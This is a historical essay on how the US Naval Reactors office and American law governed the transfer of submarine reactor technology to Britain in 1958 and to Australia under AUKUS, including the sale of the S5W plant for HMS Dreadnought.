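# How the US Naval Reactors office controlled submarine propulsion technology shared with Britain and Australia

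## Naval Reactors, the submarine reactor and the two partners

Naval Reactors is the government office responsible for every nuclear reactor in the US Navy. It belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and its work runs from the first research on a reactor to the disposal of the spent fuel. At the end of 2024 it had 97 reactors in operation, most of them in submarines and aircraft carriers, according to its own handbook (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025).

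The United States has shared this technology with two countries. Under an agreement of July 1958, Britain bought a complete American submarine reactor plant for HMS Dreadnought, its first nuclear submarine. Australia followed under AUKUS, the security partnership the three countries announced in September 2021. Jones (2021), in *United Kingdom Submarine Nuclear Propulsion*, counted only five states besides the United States with nuclear submarines: Russia, Britain, France, China and India. The two transfers are therefore rare cases of a state sharing a closely guarded and dangerous technology while trying to keep some control over it. Any international project to build advanced AI would face the same problem.

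### How a reactor drives a submarine

A submerged diesel submarine runs on batteries, and its engines need air to recharge them, so it must repeatedly return to the surface or close to it. A reactor needs no air because it burns nothing. American and British submarines use pressurised water reactors (PWRs).

The heat starts in the core, an assembly of uranium fuel elements inside a heavy steel pressure vessel. When a neutron splits an atom of uranium-235, the fission releases heat and more neutrons. The reaction holds steady when, on average, exactly one of those neutrons splits another atom. Operators regulate the reaction with control rods made of a material that absorbs neutrons, such as hafnium, and inserting the rods fully stops it. Pumps force water through hundreds of channels between the fuel elements. The water carries the heat away and slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely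 to split further atoms. It would boil if it were not under pressure. The designers wanted to prevent boiling because they believed that bubbles would make the reactor harder to control (Hewlett and Duncan, *Nuclear Navy*, 1974).

The hot water flows from the core to the steam generator, where it runs through a bank of tubes. Heat passes through the tube walls and boils a separate body of water at lower pressure. Water that has been through the core is radioactive, so the whole primary circuit (vessel, pumps, pipes and steam generator) sits behind shielding to protect the crew. Because the two bodies of water never mix, the steam is not radioactive and the engine room needs no shield. The steam spins the main turbines, which turn the propeller shaft, and the turbine generators, which supply the boat's electricity. It then condenses, and feed pumps return the water to the steam generator.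 A submarine with such a plant can stay submerged for roughly as long as its food lasts.

All of this has to fit inside a hull, and how small the core can be depends heavily on the fuel. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. A small core also loses more of its neutrons through its surface, because it has more surface for its volume than a large one. A designer who wants a small core must therefore raise the share of uranium-235, so that enough neutrons meet an atom they can split before they escape. Highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, makes this possible. It also packs many years of fuel into the space. The first American submarine core lasted about 62,000 miles, whereas the core of a current Virginia-class boat should last the ship's whole planned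 life of 33 years.

From 1949, British designers worked on a submarine reactor that used gas as the coolant, graphite to slow the neutrons, and uranium enriched to only about twice the natural level. According to Jones, a former Royal Navy submariner, the Admiralty had in mind a boat of about 2,500 tons in June 1950. But the reactor core was 18 feet across, when the British believed the American one to be about 6, and successive studies increased the boat to 3,700 and then 4,500 tons on the surface, with a pressure hull 31 feet in diameter. A paper design with a water-cooled reactor was 2,480 tons, with a 22-foot hull. The graphite and gas surely accounted for some of the bulk, so these figures do not isolate the effect of enrichment, but Jones treats the weak fuel as the central problem. Britain had a small plant that made HEU, but its whole output went to the weapons programme, and the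 submarine project largely stopped from 1952 until a bigger plant became available in 1956.

Nuclear weapons and submarine reactors compete for the same HEU. This makes the reactors awkward to share, because a country that receives the fuel could also use it in a weapon.

### Rickover and control at home

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineering officer, created the office and ran it for more than 33 years. In 1946 the Navy sent him with a small group to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn reactor technology. That year Congress gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, sole responsibility for developing atomic energy, so the Navy could not build a reactor by itself. Rickover got around this by heading both the Navy's nuclear power branch, from August 1948, and the Commission's naval reactors branch. USS Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, put to sea in January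 1955. The office's director still holds both positions, with the Department of Energy now in the Commission's place. A statute makes the office responsible for research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and disposal, and for selecting and training crews. Admiral Bill Houston (2025), its director, told a Senate subcommittee that he directly supervises the laboratories and the related work in the shipyards.

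Private companies did the designing and building: Westinghouse at the Bettis laboratory in Pittsburgh, General Electric at the Knolls laboratory in Schenectady, and shipyards such as Electric Boat in Connecticut. In most government projects of the time, officials administered the contract and left technical judgement to the firm. Rickover instead filled his headquarters with engineers who could judge the work themselves. They had no drawing boards or test equipment in Washington, but they questioned the contractors' designs and demanded proof, usually through extensive testing, that the equipment would work. This made the office the technical authority, the body that must approve a design or procedure before anyone uses it. According to its handbook, headquarters staff make all major technical decisions, and headquarters representatives watch the work on site.

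According to Hewlett and Duncan, Rickover's staff could make suggestions and raise objections but could not give a contractor direct orders, because Rickover wanted the firm to remain responsible for what it built. They add that the distinction was often slight, since headquarters sometimes rejected one solution after another until the firm proposed the one headquarters had wanted all along. Duncan (1990), in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, found the same rule in the seventeen field offices, whose representatives had to tell a shipyard what was wrong without telling it what to do. The representatives telephoned Rickover on fixed days, wrote to him every week, and were not allowed to socialize with the contractor's employees.

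Firms put up with this because Rickover controlled large contracts and had strong friends in Congress. Hewlett and Duncan judge that he largely got his way at Bettis but had only limited success at Knolls, after years of argument. Where he depended on somebody he could not direct, he tried to take over the task. For example, the Commission's New York office was buying zirconium for reactor cores too slowly for his taste, so in 1950 he won the authority to procure it himself. He had a production plant running at Bettis about twelve weeks after he approved the plans. Britain and Australia were not contractors, so the office could not control them in these ways. Its control over them had to come from what American law allowed to leave the country, what the office chose to hand over, and the conditions attached to it.

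### What the partners could receive, and what control over them could mean

"Sharing submarine technology" can mean handing over any of five things, and the means of controlling each are different.

- Information covers designs, specifications, test results and operating procedures. Law and secrecy rules control it before it leaves, but nobody can take it back afterwards, and some of it gets out by open routes. While American law still barred transfers, British engineers pieced together what they could from congressional reports, Commission reports and press releases. Rickover himself had data on zirconium published, because he wanted industry to make more of it.
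- Equipment means anything from a pump to a whole reactor plant. The supplier can sell one plant and refuse a second. It is also hard to copy: the heavy components must survive battle shock, run quietly and take rapid changes of power, and each needs four to eight years of machining, welding and testing.
- Fuel is a physical stock that the supplier can weigh, count and deliver inside a sealed reactor. A partner with its own enrichment plant does not depend on the supplier for it. Britain had one by the time it bought its American plant.
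- Trained people carry knowledge that no drawing holds. An American officer spends 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 learning on a working reactor before going to sea, so whoever runs the schools and the training reactors decides who can learn this way.
- The right to pass things on, which the agreements call retransfer, is purely a legal permission. A partner may hold a drawing, understand it and build from it, and still need American consent before showing it to a third country.

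Different aims of control are just as easy to confuse. The United States might want a say in how a partner uses the plant it has received, including who operates it, how they maintain it, and what happens to the fuel. It might want a say in the reactors the partner designs later, or in the partner's dealings with others.

Success in one of these is weak evidence of success in the rest. Of the 32 nuclear submarines that Britain had built by 2021, 31 had reactors designed and built by Rolls-Royce, and Jones holds that the British improved on the American core independently of the United States. If that is right, American control over later British designs was slight. Rickover had expected Britain to become able to produce and improve its own plants once it had the first, so slight control would not show that Washington had tried to keep it and failed. Nor would it show that Britain was free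 to share what it had learned with, say, France or Canada. Australia's position is nearly the reverse. From the early 2030s it is to buy at least three Virginia-class submarines and operate them as sovereign Australian warships, but it will not have designed their reactors, and their crews will have trained at American schools.

### The record, and a short chronology

Most of what is public about Naval Reactors comes from people close to it. Hewlett and Duncan were historians on the Atomic Energy Commission's staff, and Rickover had urged them to write. He opened his files to them, but neither he nor his staff saw the manuscript until it was finished. The review covered only factual accuracy and secrecy. They warn that secrecy kept engineering detail out of the book, and their account stops at the end of 1962, a few months before Dreadnought entered service. Duncan also wrote with official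 authorisation. The handbook is the office's own account of itself, and it is useful on structure and powers but omits disputes.

On the British side, Jones had privileged access to files that the Royal Navy has not released, which makes his article valuable but parts of it hard for anyone else to check. He also quotes participants, whose memories must be treated with more caution. Jack Edwards, the senior scientist on the British reactor team in the 1950s, wrote some forty years afterwards that Britain would have built its own nuclear submarine without American help, with a delay of perhaps two years. He may have been right, but the American purchase had displaced his own team's design. The texts of the 1958 agreement and the AUKUS propulsion agreement record exactly what the governments promised, but they seldom show what engineers went on to exchange. Much of the record of those exchanges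 is still secret in all three countries.

The main dates are these:

- 1946: The Atomic Energy Act creates the Atomic Energy Commission and ends the transfer of American nuclear technology to other countries, Britain included. Rickover goes to Oak Ridge.
- 1958: The United States and Britain sign their agreement on atomic energy for defence on 3 July.
- 1963: The Royal Navy commissions HMS Dreadnought, with its American S5W reactor plant, on 17 April.
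- 2021: Australia, Britain and the United States announce AUKUS in September and say that Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines.
- 2023: On 13 March the three governments publish their plan: more visits by American submarines to Australia, then the sale of Virginia-class boats, then a new class, SSN-AUKUS, that combines a British design with American technology.
- 2025: The AUKUS propulsion agreement enters into force in January.

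## The 1958 agreement and the American law behind it

Under *42 USC 2161*, the US government may not exchange Restricted Data with another nation except as one section of the Atomic Energy Act allows. Restricted Data is the legal category for secret atomic information. It includes information about submarine reactors because it covers data on using enriched uranium to produce energy. Other sections restrict the transfer of nuclear material. Sending a reactor abroad therefore requires one legal exception for the drawings and another for the machinery and fuel.

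### From the ban of 1946 to the exception of 1958

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 originally made no exception for allies. By the early 1950s the National Security Council, which advises the President on defence and foreign policy, wanted to tell selected allies more, but Congress had to change the law first. The Council argued in a policy statement, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*, that allies who knew more could plan their defences better and would be readier to act with the United States in a crisis.

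In 1954 Congress passed a new Act that let the Atomic Energy Commission share Restricted Data on a list of subjects, one of which was simply "reactor development". The executive took this to include military reactors and had a supporting opinion from the Attorney General. In 1956 it amended its civil atomic agreement with Canada to permit exchanges on military propulsion reactors. It apparently made a similar amendment with Britain, since the 1958 agreement took over part of a civil agreement that had been amended in June 1956.

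The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a committee of both houses that oversaw the Commission, objected. In a letter to President Eisenhower that July, the committee's chairman, Anderson (1956), wrote that the two sides honestly disagreed about what the Act meant. He was evidently concerned about reactors with no immediate uses outside the military, such as submarine plants. He had no complaint about "package power" reactors, which did have such uses.

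The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, issued a Declaration of Common Purpose later that month, in which Eisenhower promised to ask Congress for any changes to the Act the two countries needed to cooperate. Congress made the changes in an amendment that became law on 2 July 1958.

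The amendment created new provisions for sharing military reactors. It also narrowed an old provision by changing "reactor development" in the 1954 list to "civilian reactor development", according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. This settled the 1956 dispute in the committee's favour. The executive could now share submarine reactor data with an ally, but only under the new provisions, which set stricter tests.

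### The route through sections 91c, 144c and 123

Section 91c, in the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 85-479* (1958), covers equipment and fuel. It lets the President authorise the Commission or the Department of Defense, each with the other's assistance, to sell, lease or lend another nation "utilization facilities for military applications", which include reactors. The Department of Energy has since taken over the Commission's part. The section also allows transfers of non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons and of material for weapons, but only to a country that has made substantial progress towards its own atomic weapons. The clauses on reactors and reactor fuel have no such condition. That made little difference to Britain, which already had nuclear weapons, but it means that a country without them, such as Australia, can receive a submarine reactor under the same provision.

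Section 144c covers Restricted Data on the research, development or design of military reactors. The receiving nation must be making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence under an international arrangement with the United States.

Both sections require the President to find that the cooperation will promote the common defence and security and will not be an unreasonable risk to it. None of the three sections defines "unreasonable risk", so the finding is a judgement about a particular partner and item. Section 91c also requires a finding on each proposed transfer arrangement, so a general finding that cooperation with Britain is safe would not be enough to ship a reactor.

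Under an executive order of September 1959, which appears in amended form in the same title of the U.S. Code, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy jointly make some of these findings for the President. If they cannot agree, the President decides. The President also keeps the power to approve the overall programme of transfers under section 91c.

Before any of this can happen, section 123 requires a formal agreement with the other country. The section now lists nine guarantees that such agreements must contain, most of which Congress added in 1978, but agreements under section 91c are exempt from five of them. What remains is this:

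- The partner must maintain the safeguards set out in the agreement for as long as it holds the material or equipment, even if the agreement ends.
- A partner without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency on all its peaceful nuclear activities.
- The partner may not pass nuclear material or Restricted Data to unauthorised persons or to other countries without American consent.
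- The partner must give the nuclear material adequate physical protection.

The statute exempts section 91c agreements from the ban on military use, although the Congressional Research Service also lists that ban among their required terms. The exemption is necessary because a submarine reactor has no civil use. The exemptions also remove the American right to demand everything back if the partner tests a nuclear weapon, and the need for American approval before the partner reprocesses the fuel or stores highly enriched uranium in a new place. In these respects, the statutory minimum is much weaker for a military agreement than for a civil one, though American negotiators can ask for more.

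Congress also hears about military agreements later than civil ones. For a civil agreement, the President must keep the foreign affairs committees informed of the negotiations and consult them for at least thirty days before he approves the text. Neither duty applies to a military agreement under section 91c. The Secretary of Energy or of Defense submits it to the President, who approves it and sends it to the foreign affairs and armed services committees of both houses. It must then remain before Congress for sixty days of continuous session.

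At the end of the sixty days the agreement can take effect unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution against it. In 1958 the two houses could block an agreement by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. Congress replaced this with the joint resolution in 1985. The President can veto a joint resolution, and he will already have approved the agreement, so its opponents would probably need two-thirds of each house to override him.

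The latest amendment to the British agreement went through all these steps in about seven months. The two Secretaries sent their joint memorandum on 19 April 2024, and the President recorded his agreement on 16 July (Biden 2024, *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Amendment to the 1958 Agreement*). The governments signed the amendment on 25 July, Congress received the text on 29 July, and the amendment entered into force on 14 November.

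### What the United States promised in 1958

The original agreement moved much faster. On 3 July 1958, the day after the new law took effect, the Secretary of Defense and the acting chairman of the Commission recommended it in a joint letter. President Eisenhower approved it the same day, as he told them in *Memorandum Concerning Proposed Agreement With the United Kingdom* (1958), and the two governments signed it in Washington. They must have settled most of the text before the law allowed what the agreement promised. Congress had set a shorter waiting period of thirty days for that session, and the agreement came into force on 4 August.

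Most of the agreement concerns atomic weapons, but Article III of the text printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), is devoted to submarine propulsion. The American government promised to authorise "a person" to sell Britain one complete submarine nuclear propulsion plant, along with spare parts agreed by the two governments. The agreement defines "person" to include companies but not the Atomic Energy Commission, so the Commission could not be the seller. It defines "plant" to include the steam and electrical systems needed for propulsion as well as the reactor. The sale was subject to terms and conditions acceptable to the American government, which could therefore add requirements that the treaty did not mention.

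The seller could also give Britain classified information on the plant's safety features and whatever else was necessary for its "design, manufacture and operation". Information on manufacture went well beyond what a customer needs to run a plant. In Article IX, the patent article, each government also licensed the other to make and use any invention it owned that was incorporated in the plant. Britain had to use what it received for defence plans in the two countries' mutual interest. The agreement limited American sales to one plant, but it did not limit how many plants Britain could build with the information.

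For ten years, the United States would sell Britain agreed amounts of uranium-235 for this plant, at the price the Commission charged American customers, and would authorise the sale of replacement cores. It would also reprocess the uranium on request. It promised to exchange classified information on reprocessing this type of fuel, including the design of the facilities, so that Britain could learn to do this itself.

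Article IV of the 1958 agreement made each party responsible for how it used what it received, and the supplier did not warrant that its information was accurate or complete. Once the plant had left the United States, Article III required Britain to cover the American government against any liability for damage or injury, even if the design was the cause. An accident aboard a British submarine could still have embarrassed Naval Reactors.

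The patent article gave rights to both governments. If a British invention derived from the American plant and was mainly useful in atomic energy, as most reactor improvements would be, the British government had to obtain the necessary rights, including from its contractors. It then had to assign the American rights to the United States and grant it a free licence to use the invention everywhere else. Britain kept a free licence. The United States could therefore use British improvements, but the article gave it no power to approve or stop them.

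The agreement's strongest continuing powers were over access. Article VI required each government to keep its security standards at least as strict as they were when the agreement began. It also let the supplier specify which categories of people could see an item and otherwise restrict its distribution as the supplier thought necessary. Under Article VII, Britain could not pass American information or equipment to a third country unless the United States authorised it or had already given that country the same information. This restriction went further than the present section 123, which requires consent for passing on material and data but not for passing on a military reactor itself.

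### What the 1958 text left out

Article III did not promise a second plant, and its duty to provide information covered only the plant sold. If American engineers designed a quieter pump or a longer-lived core in 1960, the article gave Britain no claim to it. Ministers did not suggest otherwise at home. In the statement recorded in Hansard's *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*, they told the Commons that Britain was buying one complete plant, and they preferred not to predict the practical results.

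Article II allowed a wider exchange, listing five purposes for which the parties would share classified information. The fifth was the research, development and design of military reactors, and it alone was qualified by the words "to the extent and by such means as may be agreed". The parties also had to determine jointly that any piece of information was necessary, and under Article I each government had to judge for itself that sharing was not an unreasonable risk. An American refusal to discuss a newer reactor would therefore have been hard to call a breach.

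Either government could end Article II by giving a year's notice, effective at the end of the first ten years or of any later five-year term. The rest of the agreement would last until both governments agreed to end it.

The treaty gave the United States few rights over the submarine. No article lets American officials inspect the reactor, approve its operating procedures or examine its crew. They could obtain such powers only through the terms of the sale or Britain's need for further help.

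### The amendments of 2014 and 2024

The two governments had amended the agreement ten times by November 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). But they left the propulsion article almost unchanged for more than half a century. Butler (2004) compiled the amended text in *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* from American sources because the British government had declined to give campaigners an official version. In her text, Article III still provides for one plant and ten years of fuel, although that period had ended in 1968. Her compilation is unofficial, but it matches the wording that the governments replaced in 2014.

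A further agreement in 1959 added a separate article, III bis, to provide for nuclear material. Information on later reactors still depended on the qualified promise in Article II. The table shows what changed for propulsion.

| | 1958 | 2014 amendment | 2024 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | The United States will authorise the sale of one submarine plant | It may authorise sales of submarine plants and parts | Either government may sell the other naval plants and parts, directly or through others |
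| Information under Article III | Safety, design, manufacture and operation of that plant | Design, manufacture and operation of submarine plants | Also research, development, maintenance, regulation and disposal |
| Uranium under Article III | For that plant, for ten years | For any plant transferred, with no time limit | For any naval plant, supplied by either government |
| Liability | Britain indemnifies the United States | Unchanged in substance | The recipient waives its own claims, except contract claims |

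The 1958 agreement required the United States to authorise one sale. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2014) widened what the United States could supply and allowed it to authorise many sales, but did not require it to authorise any.

In 2024 the governments made the article reciprocal, so Britain can now be the supplier, with a supplier's rights. They also replaced "submarine" with "naval", which brings in surface ships. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) removes Article II's qualification about the extent and means of exchange for military reactors, though it still requires a joint finding of necessity. A new paragraph obliges the supplying government to apply its own "internal processes" before it releases information, so an office with strict disclosure rules can keep them.

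The amendment adds the agreement's first definition of naval nuclear propulsion information (NNPI). The definition covers everything from design and testing to training and repair, for support facilities on shore as well as ships. It includes unclassified information that the governments control, so even an unclassified maintenance document can fall under the agreement. If the agreement ends, the main duties on security, use and onward transfer will continue to apply to everything already supplied. The governments handle disputes by consulting each other, without referring them to an outside body.

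Article III bis was the only part of the agreement with an expiry date. It covers weapon parts and nuclear material, including material for military reactors, and the governments had recently been renewing it every ten years. It was due to lapse on 31 December 2024, but the governments removed the deadline in an amendment that took effect on 14 November. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, the aim was to make the whole agreement enduring. Britain no longer depends on a renewal passing through Congress every decade. The United States has given up a regular opportunity to reopen the terms, although it still has to agree the quantities, times and conditions of each transfer.

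### Naval Reactors' formal part, and Rickover's influence

Naval Reactors had no formal say in the 1958 agreement. The office does not appear in sections 91c, 144c or 123, in the executive order on the risk findings, in Eisenhower's memorandum or in the agreement itself. The President, the Secretary of Defense and the Commission made the formal decisions, the State Department signed, and Congress could object. Rickover's two posts let him advise both the Commission and the Navy, but his superiors could legally have recommended the sale over his objection.

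Rickover could also affect the outcome through Congress, where he had strong friends. The Joint Committee drafted the 1958 amendment itself, according to the Senate report collected in the U.S. Congress's *Hearings on Amendment to Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1958). It had objected two years earlier to sharing military reactor data. If Rickover had told its members that the sale was dangerous, he could probably have made the propulsion provisions much harder to pass. It is unclear whether he helped shape their wording, and the committee already had firm views of its own.

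Secrecy gave the committee's opinion more weight. Ramey, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, recalled that during the debate on the amendments several members of the House asked how they would learn about the problems in a military agreement they were supposed to review. Members of the Joint Committee assured them that the committee would keep them informed. Most of Congress therefore relied on a small group of colleagues, which would have increased any influence Rickover had with that group. The Joint Committee no longer exists, and military agreements now go to four committees, so Rickover's successors have no single committee to persuade.

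The office probably had its more lasting influence after the treaty was drafted. The treaty left the governments to settle the terms of the sale, the spare parts and the extent of later exchanges, and someone had to judge what was necessary and what was safe to release. The people in the American government best able to judge that worked for Rickover.

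## The sale of one S5W reactor plant for HMS Dreadnought

When the two governments signed the 1958 agreement, British engineers had been designing their own pressurised water reactor for about three years. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, had already ordered a submarine to carry it. That submarine, HMS Dreadnought, went to sea with an American plant instead. Rickover proposed the purchase himself, partly because the British designers were sending his staff so many questions.

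### Britain's own reactor

The gas-cooled design that Britain dropped in 1952 came from the Atomic Energy Research Establishment at Harwell, which was mainly concerned with generating electricity. Harwell's scientists had studied the water-cooled reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, decided that gas-cooled reactors were inherently safer, and left water-cooled ones out of their programme. Jones estimates that this delayed serious British work on pressurised water reactors by four years. In 1953 the naval section at Harwell shrank to four people.

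The Admiralty began to rebuild the section in 1954. Horlick (1982), in *Submarine Propulsion in the Royal Navy*, attributes this to the American successes and a better supply of enriched uranium at home. Horlick was then the navy's chief engineer officer, so he knew the programme well but was also proud of it. Early in 1955 the section chose a pressurised water reactor with highly enriched fuel, as Rickover's engineers had done. That December the Admiralty told the Treasury that it wanted a plant that delivered 15,000 to 20,000 horsepower to the propeller shaft. It expected the work to take six to eight years and cost about £10 million. The Treasury agreed in January 1956, but it allowed only £300,000 for the first year and promised nothing beyond a prototype.

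The prototype was to be a complete set of submarine machinery on land, inside a submarine hull, at Dounreay in the north of Scotland. The Admiralty wanted the prototype's reactor running by January 1960 and the first submarine's by mid-1962. Vickers-Armstrongs was the main contractor. Under it, Rolls-Royce was responsible for the reactor core and its controls, and Foster Wheeler for the pressure vessel, the primary circuit and the steam generators.

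To keep to these dates, the designers had to fix the main features of the core by autumn 1956 and test them in a zero-energy reactor by the following spring. Such a reactor produces almost no heat, so physicists can measure how a chain reaction behaves in a new arrangement of fuel without cooling it. Their reactor, Neptune, first sustained a chain reaction at Harwell on 7 November 1957, about half a year late. By December, 160 professional staff were working on the project at Harwell, and Vickers had nearly finished a full-size wooden model of the plant at Southampton.

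The team had little experimental data. According to Horlick, one of its worst disputes was over which steel to use for the primary circuit, because nobody knew enough about how the candidate steels would corrode or withstand radiation. The team chose a low-alloy steel over stainless steel, which chlorides can crack.

Contact with the Americans changed the British fuel design. The British had planned to put uranium oxide in steel, partly because they doubted that they could get enough refined zirconium. But steel absorbs more neutrons than zirconium, so a zirconium core would need only a little over half as much uranium-235 to keep the reaction going. The UK Atomic Energy Authority warned, however, that zirconium would complicate its planned plant for reprocessing used fuel and add £400,000 to the cost, and that expanding British zirconium production would cost another £250,000. On 30 July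 1957 Rear Admiral Wilson, who was in charge of the navy's nuclear propulsion work, still recommended steel. On 8 October he told the navy's senior officers that the Americans had reprocessed a zirconium core and would share the data. He now wanted zirconium, even though it would delay the project by about six months.

Horlick attributes the change to what a British mission had learned in the United States that June. Those findings cannot have been enough by themselves, since Wilson was still recommending steel a month after the mission returned. The promise of reprocessing data removed the main objection. Jones suspects that politics also played a part. Mountbatten, who as First Sea Lord was the navy's professional head, feared that the Air Ministry would back a nuclear-powered tanker instead of the submarine, and a core that used much less of the scarce uranium made the submarine easier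 to defend. Jones admits that this is conjecture.

### Rickover's visits and offers

Rickover first toured British facilities in August 1956. He met Mountbatten, who found him as ready to help as the law allowed, according to *UK Nuclear Submarine* by the Naval Reactors Historical Association (NR-HA). The association is a private body that supports people who worked for the office. Its account draws on a lecture by Vice Admiral Sir Robert Hill of the Royal Navy and a thesis by Jones, so it is not fully independent of Jones's article.

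On a second visit in May 1957, Rickover gave a presentation at the Admiralty and invited the British to send a technical mission. Nineteen people went from 10 to 25 June and saw the Nautilus prototype in Idaho, the Electric Boat shipyard, the Knolls laboratory and the naval shipyard at Portsmouth, New Hampshire. Rickover visited Britain a third time in late January 1958. A junior Admiralty minister told the Commons (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 February 1958*) that he had come at British invitation under the two governments' agreement to exchange information about submarine propulsion. Rickover had long talks with the contractors and officials.

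In October 1957, shortly after Sputnik, Rickover suggested to Lord Selkirk, the minister responsible for the navy, that Britain might buy a plant like the one in Nautilus for about $11 million to $15 million. In January 1958 he proposed the S3W, the plant of the newer USS Skate. Duncan notes that the Atomic Energy Act did not permit the transfer of a propulsion reactor or its fuel, so Rickover could not yet have delivered either plant.

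He made the January offer because a purchase would free his staff from the numerous queries coming from Britain. The British were in the middle of a design, so they could ask about any weld, pump or fuel element, and an American engineer would have to work out each answer and whether he was allowed to give it. The drawings of a finished plant would settle many such questions at once.

The two sides also disagreed about how to share information. Rickover wanted it to pass between the two governments, not directly between industrial sites in the two countries. According to NR-HA, this remained a serious obstacle until he asked Mountbatten whether the British wanted to satisfy their pride or to build a nuclear submarine as quickly as possible. Mountbatten chose speed, and they had a deal in five minutes. This account surely compresses what happened, because although the Treasury approved an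 £8 million purchase in February, the Admiralty still had to choose a plant and Congress had to change the law.

Rickover did not generally favour sharing submarine propulsion technology. In December 1957 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, offered to cooperate on it with any interested NATO member, and nobody had told Naval Reactors beforehand. On 27 February 1958, weeks after offering Britain the S3W, Rickover told a closed session of the Joint Committee that Soviet reactor technology was not far advanced and that the United States should be cautious until it was certain that the Soviet Union had nuclear submarines. He argued that the risk of the technology reaching Moscow would grow as more countries acquired it. He seems to have regarded Britain as an exception, perhaps because he had by then inspected its facilities three times.

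### Why the Admiralty chose the S5W

Rickover told the Admiralty that it could choose between the S3W and the S5W, the plant intended for USS Skipjack. He preferred the S3W because it was a proven design. The S5W had not yet been to sea, and Skipjack was still on trials in April 1959, a year after the British had decided.

The S3W was much too weak for the submarine the Admiralty wanted. Jones gives its output as 6,600 shaft horsepower, against 15,000 for the S5W and a British requirement of nominally 20,000. The power needed to drive a submerged hull rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so the S3W would have driven the same hull at only about three-quarters of the speed possible with the S5W. The S3W was also designed for two propeller shafts. Dreadnought had one, like Skipjack, and was of similar displacement, so the S5W and its machinery would fit with fewer changes.

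The Admiralty was also considering missile submarines. The US Navy planned to use the S5W in its Polaris submarines, so a British version might later power a British missile submarine. In November 1957 Mountbatten had already written that he hoped for political support for Dreadnought and "eventually the Polaris-type nuclear submarine".

Macmillan approved the choice, and Britain informed the United States in April 1958. Jones writes that Rickover had no significant objection, but NR-HA describes heated negotiations before the Americans agreed. In either case, the Americans had conceded a good deal in six months. Rickover had first offered the type of plant in the oldest American nuclear submarine, and Britain got the type about to go into the newest. Under the first offer, British engineers would have learned from a design his office had already moved on from.

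The price also seems to have risen. The Treasury approved £8 million, then worth about $22 million, which was well above the October figure, though it is unclear whether the two sums covered the same things.

### A contract between companies

The 1958 agreement ruled out the Atomic Energy Commission as the seller, so Westinghouse, which made the plant, was the obvious choice. Horlick writes that the British side had to set up a new company to deal with Westinghouse. This company, Rolls-Royce and Associates, was registered in January 1959. Rolls-Royce controlled it and owned it jointly with Vickers-Armstrongs and Foster Wheeler. *Celebrating 50 years*, Rolls-Royce's own history, describes the new company as the British government's appointed agent for the purchase.

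The contract took months to negotiate. In Hansard's *HC Deb 04 November 1958*, a minister said it was still under negotiation, and in *HC Deb 04 February 1959*, another said he hoped it would be signed soon. Vickers laid Dreadnought's keel at Barrow-in-Furness, in north-west England, on 12 June 1959.

It is unclear who insisted on a sale between companies. American law did not require it, since section 91c allowed the Commission or the Defense Department to sell a reactor directly. Rickover is an obvious candidate because he had proposed the sale and had the most to gain from a well-defined one. But in January 1958 he had argued for keeping exchanges between governments. The two positions are compatible if he was objecting to open-ended talk between engineers, because a contract for one existing plant is limited in scope. The governments may equally have chosen a sale between companies for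 commercial reasons, with little thought for his office.

It is also unclear who picked Rolls-Royce. The same three firms were already partners in the British project through Vickers Nuclear Engineering, in which Rolls-Royce was junior to Vickers on the prototype. In the new company, Rolls-Royce was senior to Vickers. It may have been chosen simply because it designed the British reactor and was therefore best able to understand an American one.

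Whoever chose it, a sale between companies suited Naval Reactors. Rolls-Royce and Associates, as the customer, could put British questions about the plant to Westinghouse instead of Rickover's headquarters. Because Westinghouse depended on his office for its work at the Bettis laboratory, Rickover could still limit what it told the buyer without having to deal with the buyer himself.

The contract also narrowed the subject from reactors in general, which the British had been asking about, to the particular plant they were buying, with an agreed list of spares. The treaty already protected the American government against liability claims, and a company contract would also tend to keep ordinary disputes, such as those over a late delivery or a faulty valve, between the two firms and away from the two navies. It is unclear what Westinghouse and Rolls-Royce and Associates agreed on such points.

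### What Britain received

The purchase covered the reactor and a complete set of propulsion machinery like Skipjack's. The hull had been meant for a British plant, so the Admiralty had to redesign part of it, though it told Parliament in November 1958 that only limited redesign would be necessary.

Rolls-Royce says it also got full access to the plant's "design philosophy". This would have been more useful than the drawings alone, because a drawing shows how thick a pipe is, but an engineer who wants to change the pipe has to know why it is that thick. The claim is plausible, since the 1958 agreement allowed Westinghouse to pass on what was necessary for design and manufacture, but it comes from the buyer's own commemorative history. According to the same history, Britain gave details of its gas-cooled power reactors in exchange. The propulsion article of the agreement provides only for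 a sale, so any such exchange must have been agreed elsewhere.

*A Tribute to Arthur Roberts OBE*, a memoir signed by Hill and eleven colleagues, describes how the British trained in the United States. Arthur Roberts, George Standen and others from Vickers went to Electric Boat to learn how to build a submarine around the plant. At the same time, Dreadnought's key engineer officers and senior ratings were qualifying as operators aboard Skipjack. American security rules let people see only what their own job required, so neither group could visit the other's place of work, although both were British and would soon be working on the same submarine. The two groups got to know each other ashore.

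American officials still decided which Britons could enter which buildings, even after the treaty, the law and the contract had cleared the technology for release. The sale therefore did not give the British general access to American sites.

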